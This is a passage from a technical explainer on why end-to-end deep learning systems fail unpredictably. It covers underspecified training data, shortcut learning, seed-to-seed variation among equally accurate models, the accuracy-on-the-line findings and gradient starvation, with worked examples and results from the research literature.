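# Why end-to-end deep learning systems can fail unpredictably: underspecified training data, shortcuts and memorisation

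## How end-to-end training picks a model, and what its test score shows

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. Developers collect inputs paired with the outputs they want, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs closely match the examples. These systems classify photographs, read X-rays, drive cars and control robot arms. Some score very well in testing and then fail on inputs that a person would find easy. Often this happens because more than one rule fits the examples, and the network has learned a different rule from the one its developers intended.

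### One network from input to output

*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) defines end-to-end learning as gradient-based learning applied to a system as a whole. This requires every part to be differentiable, so that the effect of a small change in any weight on the final output can be computed. In end-to-end driving, the whole path from sensor readings to driving commands is a single learning task. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes the older, modular design as a pipeline of many separate pieces of software. Stanley, the driverless car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, worked this way. In a modular system, engineers decide what each piece passes to the next. For instance, the perception software commonly reduces every moving object to a three-dimensional box.

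The attraction is that hand-chosen intermediate steps throw information away. Once a ball on the motorway has become a box, the later software cannot easily tell that hitting it may be safer than braking hard. An end-to-end network can keep whatever helps with the final command. The cost is that nobody specifies what the network should extract on the way, and so there is no list of boxes for an engineer to check. (The object detector in a modular car may well be a trained network too, with the same weakness on a smaller scale.)

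### What training minimises

Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels in photographs. Each photograph $x_i$ comes with a label $y_i$, the correct answer, usually supplied by a person. The network $f$ produces an output $f(x_i)$, and a loss function $\ell$ turns the mismatch between output and label into a number. Over $n$ training examples the average training loss is

$$\hat{R}_{\text{train}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

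If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average training loss is the fraction of training photographs that the network gets wrong. In practice developers use a smoother loss, because the usual training method, gradient descent, needs slopes. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Choosing the function with the lowest average training loss is called empirical risk minimisation, or standard training for short.

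The loss formula contains only outputs and labels, so two functions that give the same outputs on the $n$ examples have the same loss, however differently they behave on other inputs.

### What the held-out score guarantees

A low training loss alone does not show that a model will work on new examples. A lookup table that stored every training photograph with its label would reach zero loss but could not label a new photograph. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training, as a held-out test set, and measure the model's error on them.

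Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions that together make the held-out error a good estimate of the error to expect on new data. The test examples must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. They must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, which in practice means one source, with the same way of finding and labelling images throughout. And there must be enough of them. Under these conditions the guarantee has an exact form. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, derives it from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of independent measurements strays from its true value. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $m$ held-out examples,

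$$R(f) \le \hat{R}_{\text{test}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $R(f)$ is the expected error on fresh examples from the same source. For 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence the margin is about 4.3 percentage points, and for 10,000 it is about 1.4. A network that gets 2% of 1,000 held-out photographs wrong will thus very probably get no more than 6.3% of further photographs wrong. The size of the network does not enter into it, nor does the training method. The training error enjoys no such guarantee, because the training examples helped to pick $f$, and the inequality needs a function fixed independently of the data.

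This is a strong result, but it concerns an average. An error of 2% may be spread evenly over all photographs, or it may be total failure on one kind of photograph that makes up 2% of the source. The result also applies only to that source, and it is hard to collect new data that matches a source exactly. In 2019, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to collect a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's account, well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set. One possible cause was that researchers had tuned their models against the old test set for years. If so, the gap should have been at least as large for the newer and more accurate models, but it was smaller. Recht and colleagues therefore thought subtle differences in how the data was collected were a more likely cause. The ranking of the models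 stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are much better evidence of which model is better than of how often any model will make errors elsewhere.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment that shows how a model can get a perfect test score without revealing which rule it has learned. In this version, with numbers added, a developer has 500 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 500 of camels, all on sand. The developer shuffles them, trains a model on 800 and holds out 200 for testing. Below is a comparison of three rules that training might produce.

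| Rule | Errors on 800 training photographs | Errors on 200 held-out photographs | Answer for a cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the animal | 0 | 0 | Cow |
| Read the ground | 0 | 0 | Camel |
| Look up the stored photograph | 0 | About 100 | A guess |

The held-out test exposes the lookup table but cannot distinguish between the other two rules. A single photograph of a cow on a beach would distinguish them, but more photographs from the same pastures and deserts would not. With 200 held-out photographs, the margin in Nagarajan's bound is about 9.6 points, and the bound holds for both rules. Ten thousand more would shrink the margin to 1.4 points, again for both.

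In this example, "read the animal" is the intended rule, the relation between input and output that the developer wanted. The animal is the core feature, the part of the input that the intended rule uses. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but not in the intended use. "Read the ground" is a shortcut, a learned rule that scores well on data like the training data but uses something other than the core feature. The lookup table is an extreme case of memorisation, which is when a model gets an example right only because that example was in the training set. The move from pastures and deserts to beaches is a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use.

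Whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the model is for. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that cows and grass go together in the world as well as in the dataset. The correlation is objectionable because the developer did not intend the model to rely on it. Someone who only needed to sort photographs from these particular pastures and deserts could use the ground without a problem.

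Formal definitions of "spurious" also differ. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) counts a feature as spurious only if, during training, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. In the 1,000 photographs the animal already settles the label, so the ground adds no information and would not count as spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it did in the past, which covers the example. The wider definition is more useful, because two cues that predict the label equally well in training are enough to make a model fail later.

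The narrower definition does describe a worse situation, however. Suppose that some animals are distant or half hidden, so that reading the animal gives the right answer 95% of the time and reading the ground 97%. The shortcut then has the lower training error. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyses a simplified case with one core cue and one shortcut cue, and proves that the training data favour the shortcut exactly when it agrees with the label more reliably than the core cue does. Given a choice between the two rules, standard training then picks the shortcut with a probability that approaches one as more data from the same source are added. In a new region where the ground matched the animal only 60% of the time, the shortcut would be wrong on 40% of photographs and the intended rule still on 5%.

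The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which shows that recognition software labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture with a confidence of 0.99 but missed or poorly classified cows on a beach. Those pictures are illustrations, but the paper's main study used images from automatic wildlife cameras and found that recognition carried over poorly to camera locations absent from the training data. On ImageNet, *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects to spurious correlations, such as the answer "ski" for a picture with a ski mask and the Alps but no skis. However, these errors were counted on the benchmark's own images, where the correlations mostly hold and a shortcut mostly gives the right answer, so the figure is a poor guide to how much harm shortcuts do under a distribution shift.

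### Rules inside rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts possible rules into four nested sets. The largest contains every rule that maps inputs to outputs, most of them useless. The second contains the rules that fit the training set, and the third contains those that also pass a held-out test. The smallest contains the rules that also keep working under distribution shift, including the intended rule. A rule that fits the training set but fails the held-out test, such as the cow-and-camel lookup table, has overfitted. A shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test but fails under distribution shift.

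They illustrate the scheme with a small experiment in which they trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would pass a held-out test on such images, using either shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. The network did very well on new images with the same placement but did no better than random guessing when the placement changed, so it had been using location.

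A convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training procedure produce one rule rather than another that fits the data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the architecture, the loss function, the optimisation method and the training examples.

The boundaries between the sets are less firm than the diagram suggests. For example, memorisation can pass a held-out test if the test inputs repeat the training inputs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the example of recognising strings that consist of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the data contain only strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify, and a rule that lists those two can be shorter than a rule that checks the pattern.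 The listing rule is right on every string in that range but wrong on 000111.

The innermost set is harder to define. A rule might still work after a change of location but fail after a change of size, so whether it belongs in the set depends on which shifts one has in mind. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging, and that for complex problems it is mostly impossible to write the rule down. Developers use machine learning largely for that reason. They can test a network against particular shifts, but they have no specification to check it against.

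The framework dates from 2020, and researchers still use it. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), a study of how models generalise when developers train them to reason at greater length, takes its definition of a shortcut from it, and *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) cites it in work on auditing vision models. Much the same problem also has other names, including the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

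### In what sense the failures are unpredictable

These failures need not be random. A trained image classifier is ordinarily a fixed function, so it gives the same photograph the same answer each time. Anyone who knew that a classifier relied on the ground in a photograph could predict its mistake on the beach. Developers usually do not know which rule a classifier has learned, because a rule that will fail and one that will not can have the same training loss and held-out score. Underspecification means that a training procedure can return either kind of model with equal held-out scores.

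The usual way of making a test set adds to the problem. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference is a hint that grass is an unstable cue. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling the two collections together before the split destroys this hint. They give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets had similar blends of writers. This brought the two sets closer to one distribution, as the statistical guarantee requires, but discarded the information about what stays constant from writer to writer.

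A developer can instead test on data chosen to differ from the training data, and Geirhos and colleagues want this to become routine. They say such a test should involve a clear shift, have a well-defined right answer and be hard for current models. But the developer has to guess beforehand which differences will matter. A photo of a cow on a beach exposes a classifier that identifies cows by the ground they stand on, but a classifier that relies on coat colour could pass that test and fail on a cow with an unusually coloured coat.

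## Fifty image classifiers that differ only in their random seed

Training the same network several times and comparing the copies can show whether the training data determine which rule the network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this with systems for vision, medicine and language in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. For the main vision experiment, they trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, on ImageNet and changed only the random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, which here were the starting weights and the order of the training photographs.

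### Equal scores, different weaknesses

The fifty networks scored nearly the same on ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs. The team then tested them on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of the same photographs degraded by, for example, pixelation, motion blur, or changes in contrast or brightness. D'Amour and Heller (2021) report in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that accuracy on some of these tests varied between seeds by orders of magnitude more than accuracy on the clean photographs.

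The networks' relative robustness depended on how the images were corrupted. D'Amour and Heller followed one arbitrarily chosen network across four corruptions, and how it compared with the other networks on one poorly predicted how it compared on the rest. A developer who trains a single network gets one such profile of strengths and weaknesses and can't tell which one from the validation score.

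A similar pattern of variation appeared in a larger model trained on far more data. The team repeated the test with BiT-L, an image model pretrained on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images. This time they varied the seed only in fine-tuning, the later round of training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task, so all the copies started from the same pretrained weights.

### The set of near-optimal predictors

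D'Amour and colleagues describe the problem with a set. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain every function that the network can compute with some choice of weights, and let $R_P(f)$ be the expected loss of $f$ on fresh examples from the training source $P$. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for differences in loss too small to matter, the near-optimal predictors are

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \Big\}.$$

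In the 2022 journal version, D'Amour and colleagues define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many members of $\mathcal{F}^*$.

That is harmless if the members behave alike wherever anyone uses them. The trouble starts when they behave differently on a second distribution.

A model with two weights shows how the seed can matter. Let the model be $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and suppose that every training example has $x_1 = x_2$ and $y = x_1$. In the cow-and-camel example, $x_1$ would be the animal and $x_2$ the ground. On a training example the model returns $(w_1+w_2)x_1$, so it is exactly right whenever $w_1+w_2=1$. On the input $(1,0)$, the cow on the beach, it returns $w_1$. That is 1 for the weights $(1,0)$, 0 for $(0,1)$ and 0.5 for $(0.5,0.5)$, yet all three models have zero training loss and zero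 held-out loss.

It is possible to work out which one gradient descent will find. Take the squared loss and an example with $x_1=x_2=x$. The slope of the loss with respect to $w_1$ is $2x\big((w_1+w_2)x - x\big)$, and the slope with respect to $w_2$ is the same. Each step therefore moves both weights by the same amount, and the difference $w_1-w_2$ never changes. If training starts from the weights $a$ and $b$, it ends where the sum is 1 and the difference is still $a-b$, which gives

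$$w_1 = \frac{1+a-b}{2}.$$

Training that starts at $(0.3, -0.1)$ ends with $w_1 = 0.7$, and training that starts at $(-0.2, 0.4)$ ends with $w_1 = 0.2$. The seed determines $a$ and $b$, so it also determines the model's answer for the cow on the beach.

Statisticians and fairness researchers had already studied such sets. They call them Rashomon sets, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. They use the term predictive multiplicity when near-equally accurate models give different predictions for the same individual. For example, two classifiers that each get 10% of cases wrong can disagree about 20% of people if their errors fall on different people. D'Amour and colleagues mostly added evidence that the problem occurs in practical deep learning pipelines.

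### Underspecification and structural conflict

Another common reason that models score well on held-out data but fail in use is that the best held-out score requires the wrong feature, as with the half-hidden animals whose ground was the more reliable cue. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure mode. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, and they may have known things that the photographs did not show, so the most accurate possible model on those photographs would have to use the ink. But in a clinic the ink would not be there yet, because the model is supposed to help with the diagnosis.

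A small change turns the two-weight model into a case of structural conflict. Let $y$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let each input equal $y$ plus its own independent noise, with variance 1 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. The model now has a single best pair of weights, $w_1 = 1/6$ and $w_2 = 2/3$, and with enough data gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. Every seed therefore produces a model that weights $x_2$ four times as heavily as $x_1$ and fails in the same way if $x_2$ stops tracking $y$.

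This is why D'Amour and colleagues look for variation between copies and do not count a uniform drop as evidence. A uniform drop could happen, for example, because pixelation removed the detail that separates two breeds of dog, in which case no model could do better, or because the training data favoured a feature that pixelation removes. Neither explains why some copies do much better than others on the same degraded photographs. The better copies show that a network with the same architecture, training data and score on clean photographs could have handled the degraded ones.

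However, models trained from different seeds can agree even when the data do not determine the answer. Suppose the first version of the two-weight model always started from $(0,0)$. Every run would end at $(0.5,0.5)$, and all fifty copies would give the same wrong answer of 0.5, although the data still permit any value of $w_1$. Real networks share inductive biases too, so fifty ResNets may all learn a shortcut that some other design would avoid. Variation between seeds is therefore best read as a lower bound on how much the data leave open.

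### Three kinds of stress test

Testing the classifiers on degraded photographs is a stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to check one required behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish stratified, shifted and contrastive stress tests.

A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some attribute and compares the groups' scores. D'Amour and Heller's team applied one to a network that recognises skin conditions in photographs, grouping the photographs by the patient's estimated skin type. They reported that changing the seed changed accuracy within skin types while overall accuracy stayed stable. The evidence is thin, because the study's four significance tests gave p-values of 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03, as Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line*. A p-value is the probability of seeing at least this much variation by chance alone. Running four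 tests gives four chances of a low value, and the simplest correction multiplies the lowest by four, which makes it 0.12.

In a shifted test, the whole test set differs from the training data in some known way. Testers can transform existing inputs, as in ImageNet-C, or collect new ones by a different method or with a different instrument. The team trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a camera type absent from the training data. Performance on this camera varied more between seeds than one would expect from the ordinary validation scores, and Miller and colleagues accept this case as evidence of underspecification.

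A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on an input and on an altered version of it, such as a sentence with "she" in place of "he". It can reveal reliance on one feature that an average score hides, because gains on some inputs may cancel losses on others. Such reliance also depended on the seed. Some models built on BERT, a pretrained language model, relied more than others on correlations between gender and occupation. In another study, models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. The seed affected how much they relied on operational signals, which reflect how the hospital runs, rather than physiological signals from the patient. A model that relies on hospital routine could make errors when the routine changes, even if the patients stay the same.

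For any of these tests, the developer still has to guess beforehand what to test for. The ResNets' uneven response to pixelation was found because a benchmark with pixelated photographs already existed, and a developer who picked the best of the fifty on pixelation would have had little assurance about how it would handle changes in contrast. In the two-weight model, a single labelled example with $x_1 \ne x_2$ determines both weights, but no such small set of test examples exists for a network with millions of weights.

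D'Amour and Heller still recommend that developers specify stress tests for any system meant for real use and revise them as requirements and the world change. Once a requirement is measurable, developers can try to meet it with data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples), pretraining or built-in causal structure. In medicine, reporting guidelines such as STARD and TRIPOD already include external validation, which goes beyond testing on randomly held-out data.

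A developer who has unlabelled data from the new setting can check how often several trained models agree on it, without guessing the requirement. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy under distribution shift, finds that agreement can be a very good predictor of true performance. The rank correlation between the two was 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, and 0.926 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. But models that share a shortcut will agree even when they are all wrong, so checking agreement is much better at detecting underspecification than structural conflict.

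### When a better score carries over

The ordinary held-out score may also be more useful than the fifty ResNets suggest. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models with different architectures, training set sizes, seeds and settings. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training source and on data from a shifted source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points in many cases lay almost exactly on a straight line.

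| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | Variation explained by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected test set | 1,060 | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set | 219 | 99.6% |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 98.4% |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 88.1% |
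| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 53.6% |

As Recht and colleagues had found with ImageNet, the models generally did worse on the shifted data, but those with better held-out scores also did better on the shifted data. Where this relationship holds, a developer can choose between models using the held-out score alone.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of why this happens. Two classes form clouds of points around the centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in $d$ dimensions, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and then moves the centres by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$ (and $-\Delta$ for the other class). For a linear classifier with weight vector $\theta$, the new accuracy satisfies

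$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform, which stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%; the percentages in the table also use it. The term with $\alpha/\gamma$ is the straight line. The other term is the deviation from that line, and its size depends on how closely the shift lines up with the direction the classifier uses. In a space with many dimensions, a shift in a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the deviation is close to zero for all the classifiers. The deviation can be larger if the shift is along a direction that only some classifiers rely on, such as when cows are moved from grass to sand.

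The straight lines are compatible with the differences among the fifty ResNets, because a line can closely fit models of very different accuracy while models of equal held-out accuracy still differ on shifted data. Suppose, leaving the probit scale aside, that shifted accuracy varies along the line with a standard deviation of 15 points and that models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The line then explains $225/(225+2.25)$, or 99%, of the variation, yet two networks with the same held-out score could easily differ by two or three points on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues compared the two sets of results and found "no clear contradiction". In their own data, some ImageNet-C corruptions gave fairly clean lines, while on others accuracy varied substantially among models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

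### When it does not

Miller and colleagues found the widest scatter on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Models must decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour, and the shifted test uses images from a hospital absent from training, with its own staining and imaging methods. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so the seed was not its only cause. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation considerably, but pretraining on ImageNet did not make held-out accuracy correlate more closely with accuracy at the new hospital.

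A scatter means that the held-out score says little about accuracy at the new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a worse problem in the same images, where a higher held-out score sometimes went with a lower score at the new hospital. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, varying the number of passes produced classifiers whose accuracy at the new hospital fell as their held-out accuracy rose.

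The held-out scores in this experiment covered a narrow range, and some of the patterns are visible only on close inspection. The patterns became obvious when Teney and colleagues added a training method that pushes 24 classifiers, trained side by side, to rely on different features. The team also showed how earlier studies might have missed the effect. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the falling patterns were no longer visible. The plot showed a vertical line of models with similar held-out scores but different scores at the new hospital.

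Teney and colleagues interpret the vertical line as underspecification and the falling line as what they call misspecification, which is close to structural conflict. With underspecification, a developer may be able to improve behaviour under shift without lowering the held-out score, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this is often possible. If the line falls, the developer has to give up some held-out accuracy to get that improvement, and choosing the model with the best held-out score discards the one that would do best on shifted data. Teney and colleagues found falling patterns, to varying extents, in four of five further datasets.

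Later work has examined when the rising line fails. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, can be enough to make the correlation negative. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rising line can come from averaging over different kinds of examples. If a better model gains five points of accuracy on 80% of the shifted examples and loses five on the other 20%, its average still rises by three. The paper's search method, OODSelect, finds subsets of widely used benchmarks where the line fails. The images in these subsets are related in meaning, which makes it less likely that the search found them by luck.

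*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, on which Salaudeen worked with the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, criticises the benchmarks themselves, arguing that standard training looks so good on many of them because their shifted data do not include changes in spurious correlations that would hurt a model. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen describes a tendency in the field to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment. On the paper's account, the straight lines are real but come from a selection of mild shifts. That fits the simplified model above, in which the line depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifiers use. A developer usually has to judge without data whether a particular use will involve such a shift.

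### Seeds in language models

Training fifty copies of a large language model would be very expensive, so most evidence on how the seed affects language models comes from small models and from fine-tuning. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. They found highly consistent training dynamics across seeds, with a few outlier runs. This is somewhat reassuring, but the largest of these models has 410 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

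*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much copies of a language model differ in the probabilities they give to the next token, a word or piece of a word. The copies started out alike, converged sharply, diverged sharply and then slowly converged again. The larger models reconverged faster late in training, and the smaller ones never did. Size therefore seems to help, although unevenly. The copies agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words and on function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words.

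Fine-tuning adds more variation. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that BERT's results after fine-tuning can vary substantially with the seed, and that the starting weights and the order of the data both contribute. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds significant variability in both average scores and individual answers on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. Two runs with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, so a stable average would not rule out variation in individual answers.

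These measurements mostly concern text and tasks like those in training, where copies may agree even if they rely on different shortcuts. An experiment by McCoy and colleagues, which Teney and colleagues cite, is closer to the case of the fifty ResNets. It used BERT models trained with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their scores were similar on MNLI, the benchmark that matched their training data, but varied widely on HANS, a test set built to detect reliance on shortcuts such as the words two sentences share.

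## Images that join a digit and a photograph

BERT models trained from different seeds relied on shortcuts to different degrees, but on some datasets models learn the same shortcut in every training run. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built such a dataset by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above or below a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs a 0 with a car and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image is enough to work out the label.

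The team trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks were using, the team replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that half no longer carried any information about the label. The table gives the results as AUC, which measures how well a network's outputs separate the two classes. Perfect separation scores 1 and random guessing about 0.5.

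| Network | Ordinary test images | Photograph randomised | Digit randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

All four networks had learned to classify the images by the digit and ignore the photograph. Two other pairings of digits and photographs gave almost the same results. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the photographs when the digits were absent, so the photographs were not too hard to learn. The networks' outputs stayed essentially the same when the photographs were random, so a monitor that checked the outputs for unusual images would have missed the change.

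However, the digit was also slightly more accurate in practice (100% against 95.4%), so the joined images alone can't show whether a network would choose a simple cue over a more accurate one.

### A simpler cue that predicts less well

Shah and colleagues tested this with artificial data, where they could define simplicity exactly. They measured how simple a cue is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from it. If positive examples lie to the right of zero and negative ones to the left, a single threshold is enough. If the two classes alternate in seven bands along a line, a model needs six.

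One of their datasets had 49 coordinates with seven bands each, and each coordinate could predict the label perfectly on its own. A fiftieth coordinate needed only one threshold but was noisy, so the best accuracy possible from it was 95%. Small fully connected networks reached about 100% when trained on banded coordinates alone. With the noisy coordinate included, their accuracy on ordinary held-out data dropped to 94% to 95%, and it fell to about 50% when the team randomised that coordinate. The team tried 180 combinations of training settings, and none prevented this.

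Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. Researchers had mostly seen it as an advantage, because it may help to explain why networks do well on ordinary test data. In these experiments, changing the optimiser or activation function made no difference to it, and neither did dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). Starting from a network that already used the bands reduced reliance on the simple coordinate, but training still added some.

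The random seed mattered only when several cues were equally simple. On data with many five-band coordinates and no simpler one, networks with different seeds relied on different coordinates, and combining the predictions of ten networks improved accuracy by about 20%. When a single noisy coordinate was simpler than the rest, all the networks relied on it and made the same mistakes, so combining ten of them did not improve accuracy.

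### Gradient starvation

The logistic loss, a standard loss for two-class problems, helps to explain how one cue can block another. Write the label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$. The margin $m = y f(x)$ is then positive when the network's answer is right, and it is larger when the network is more confident. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the size of its slope is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Gradient descent multiplies each example's contribution to a weight update by this number, called the example's gradient weight. The gradient weight is 0.5 at margin 0 and about 0.018 at margin 4, so an example that the network already classifies confidently contributes very little to further learning.

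Suppose the two-weight model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, is now trained with the logistic loss, and both weights start at 0. The digit enters as $x_1 = 4y$ and the photograph as $x_2 = y$. Both cues predict the label perfectly, but the digit's signal is four times as strong. Each weight's update is proportional to its input, so $w_1$ grows four times as fast as $w_2$. Since $w_1 = 4w_2$ throughout training, the margin is $4w_1 + w_2 = 17w_2$, and 16/17 of it comes from the digit.

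When the margin reaches 4, learning has almost stopped and $w_2$ is only $4/17$, or about 0.24. If the photograph had been the only cue, training to the same margin would have raised $w_2$ to 4. The model has learned something about photographs, but too little to outweigh a conflicting digit. For an image that joins a 0 to a truck, the digit contributes about 3.76 towards "car" and the photograph about 0.24 towards "truck", so the model predicts "car". Longer training would not help, because the two weights would keep growing in the same ratio.

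*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for a related effect, in which frequent features slow down the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a general definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$, and let $z_j^*$ be the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

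$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

which means that strengthening one feature leaves the network responding less to the other. In the two-weight model, doubling the digit's strength from 4 to 8 would cut the final $w_2$ from 0.24 to 0.06. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs between two coupled features of unequal strength. Their proof assumes a network so wide that its output stays nearly linear in its weights throughout training.

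They also propose a remedy, spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on large outputs to the loss. The penalty limits how strongly the network learns the dominant feature, so it can learn more of the weaker one. They tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by training networks to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, and a network with standard training classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 95% of all images. With spectral decoupling, accuracy for the worst group rose to 83%, while average accuracy fell by three points. For this result, the team used a variant of the penalty with four settings to tune.

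A second experiment used coloured digits. The colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images, and the test images reversed the association. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. The network trained with spectral decoupling still relied on colour, as it did just as badly as the other network on test images with the colour but no digit. But it had also learned the shapes and was less confident about colour, so the shapes could outweigh it. However, the team tuned the method's settings on the test data, which a developer can't normally do. The experiment is also partly a case of structural conflict, because the shape gave the right label only 75% of the time, so colour was the better cue in training.

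### A proof for a small network

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a similar result without assuming that the network stays nearly linear. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they match. This rule is XOR ("exclusive or"), and neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

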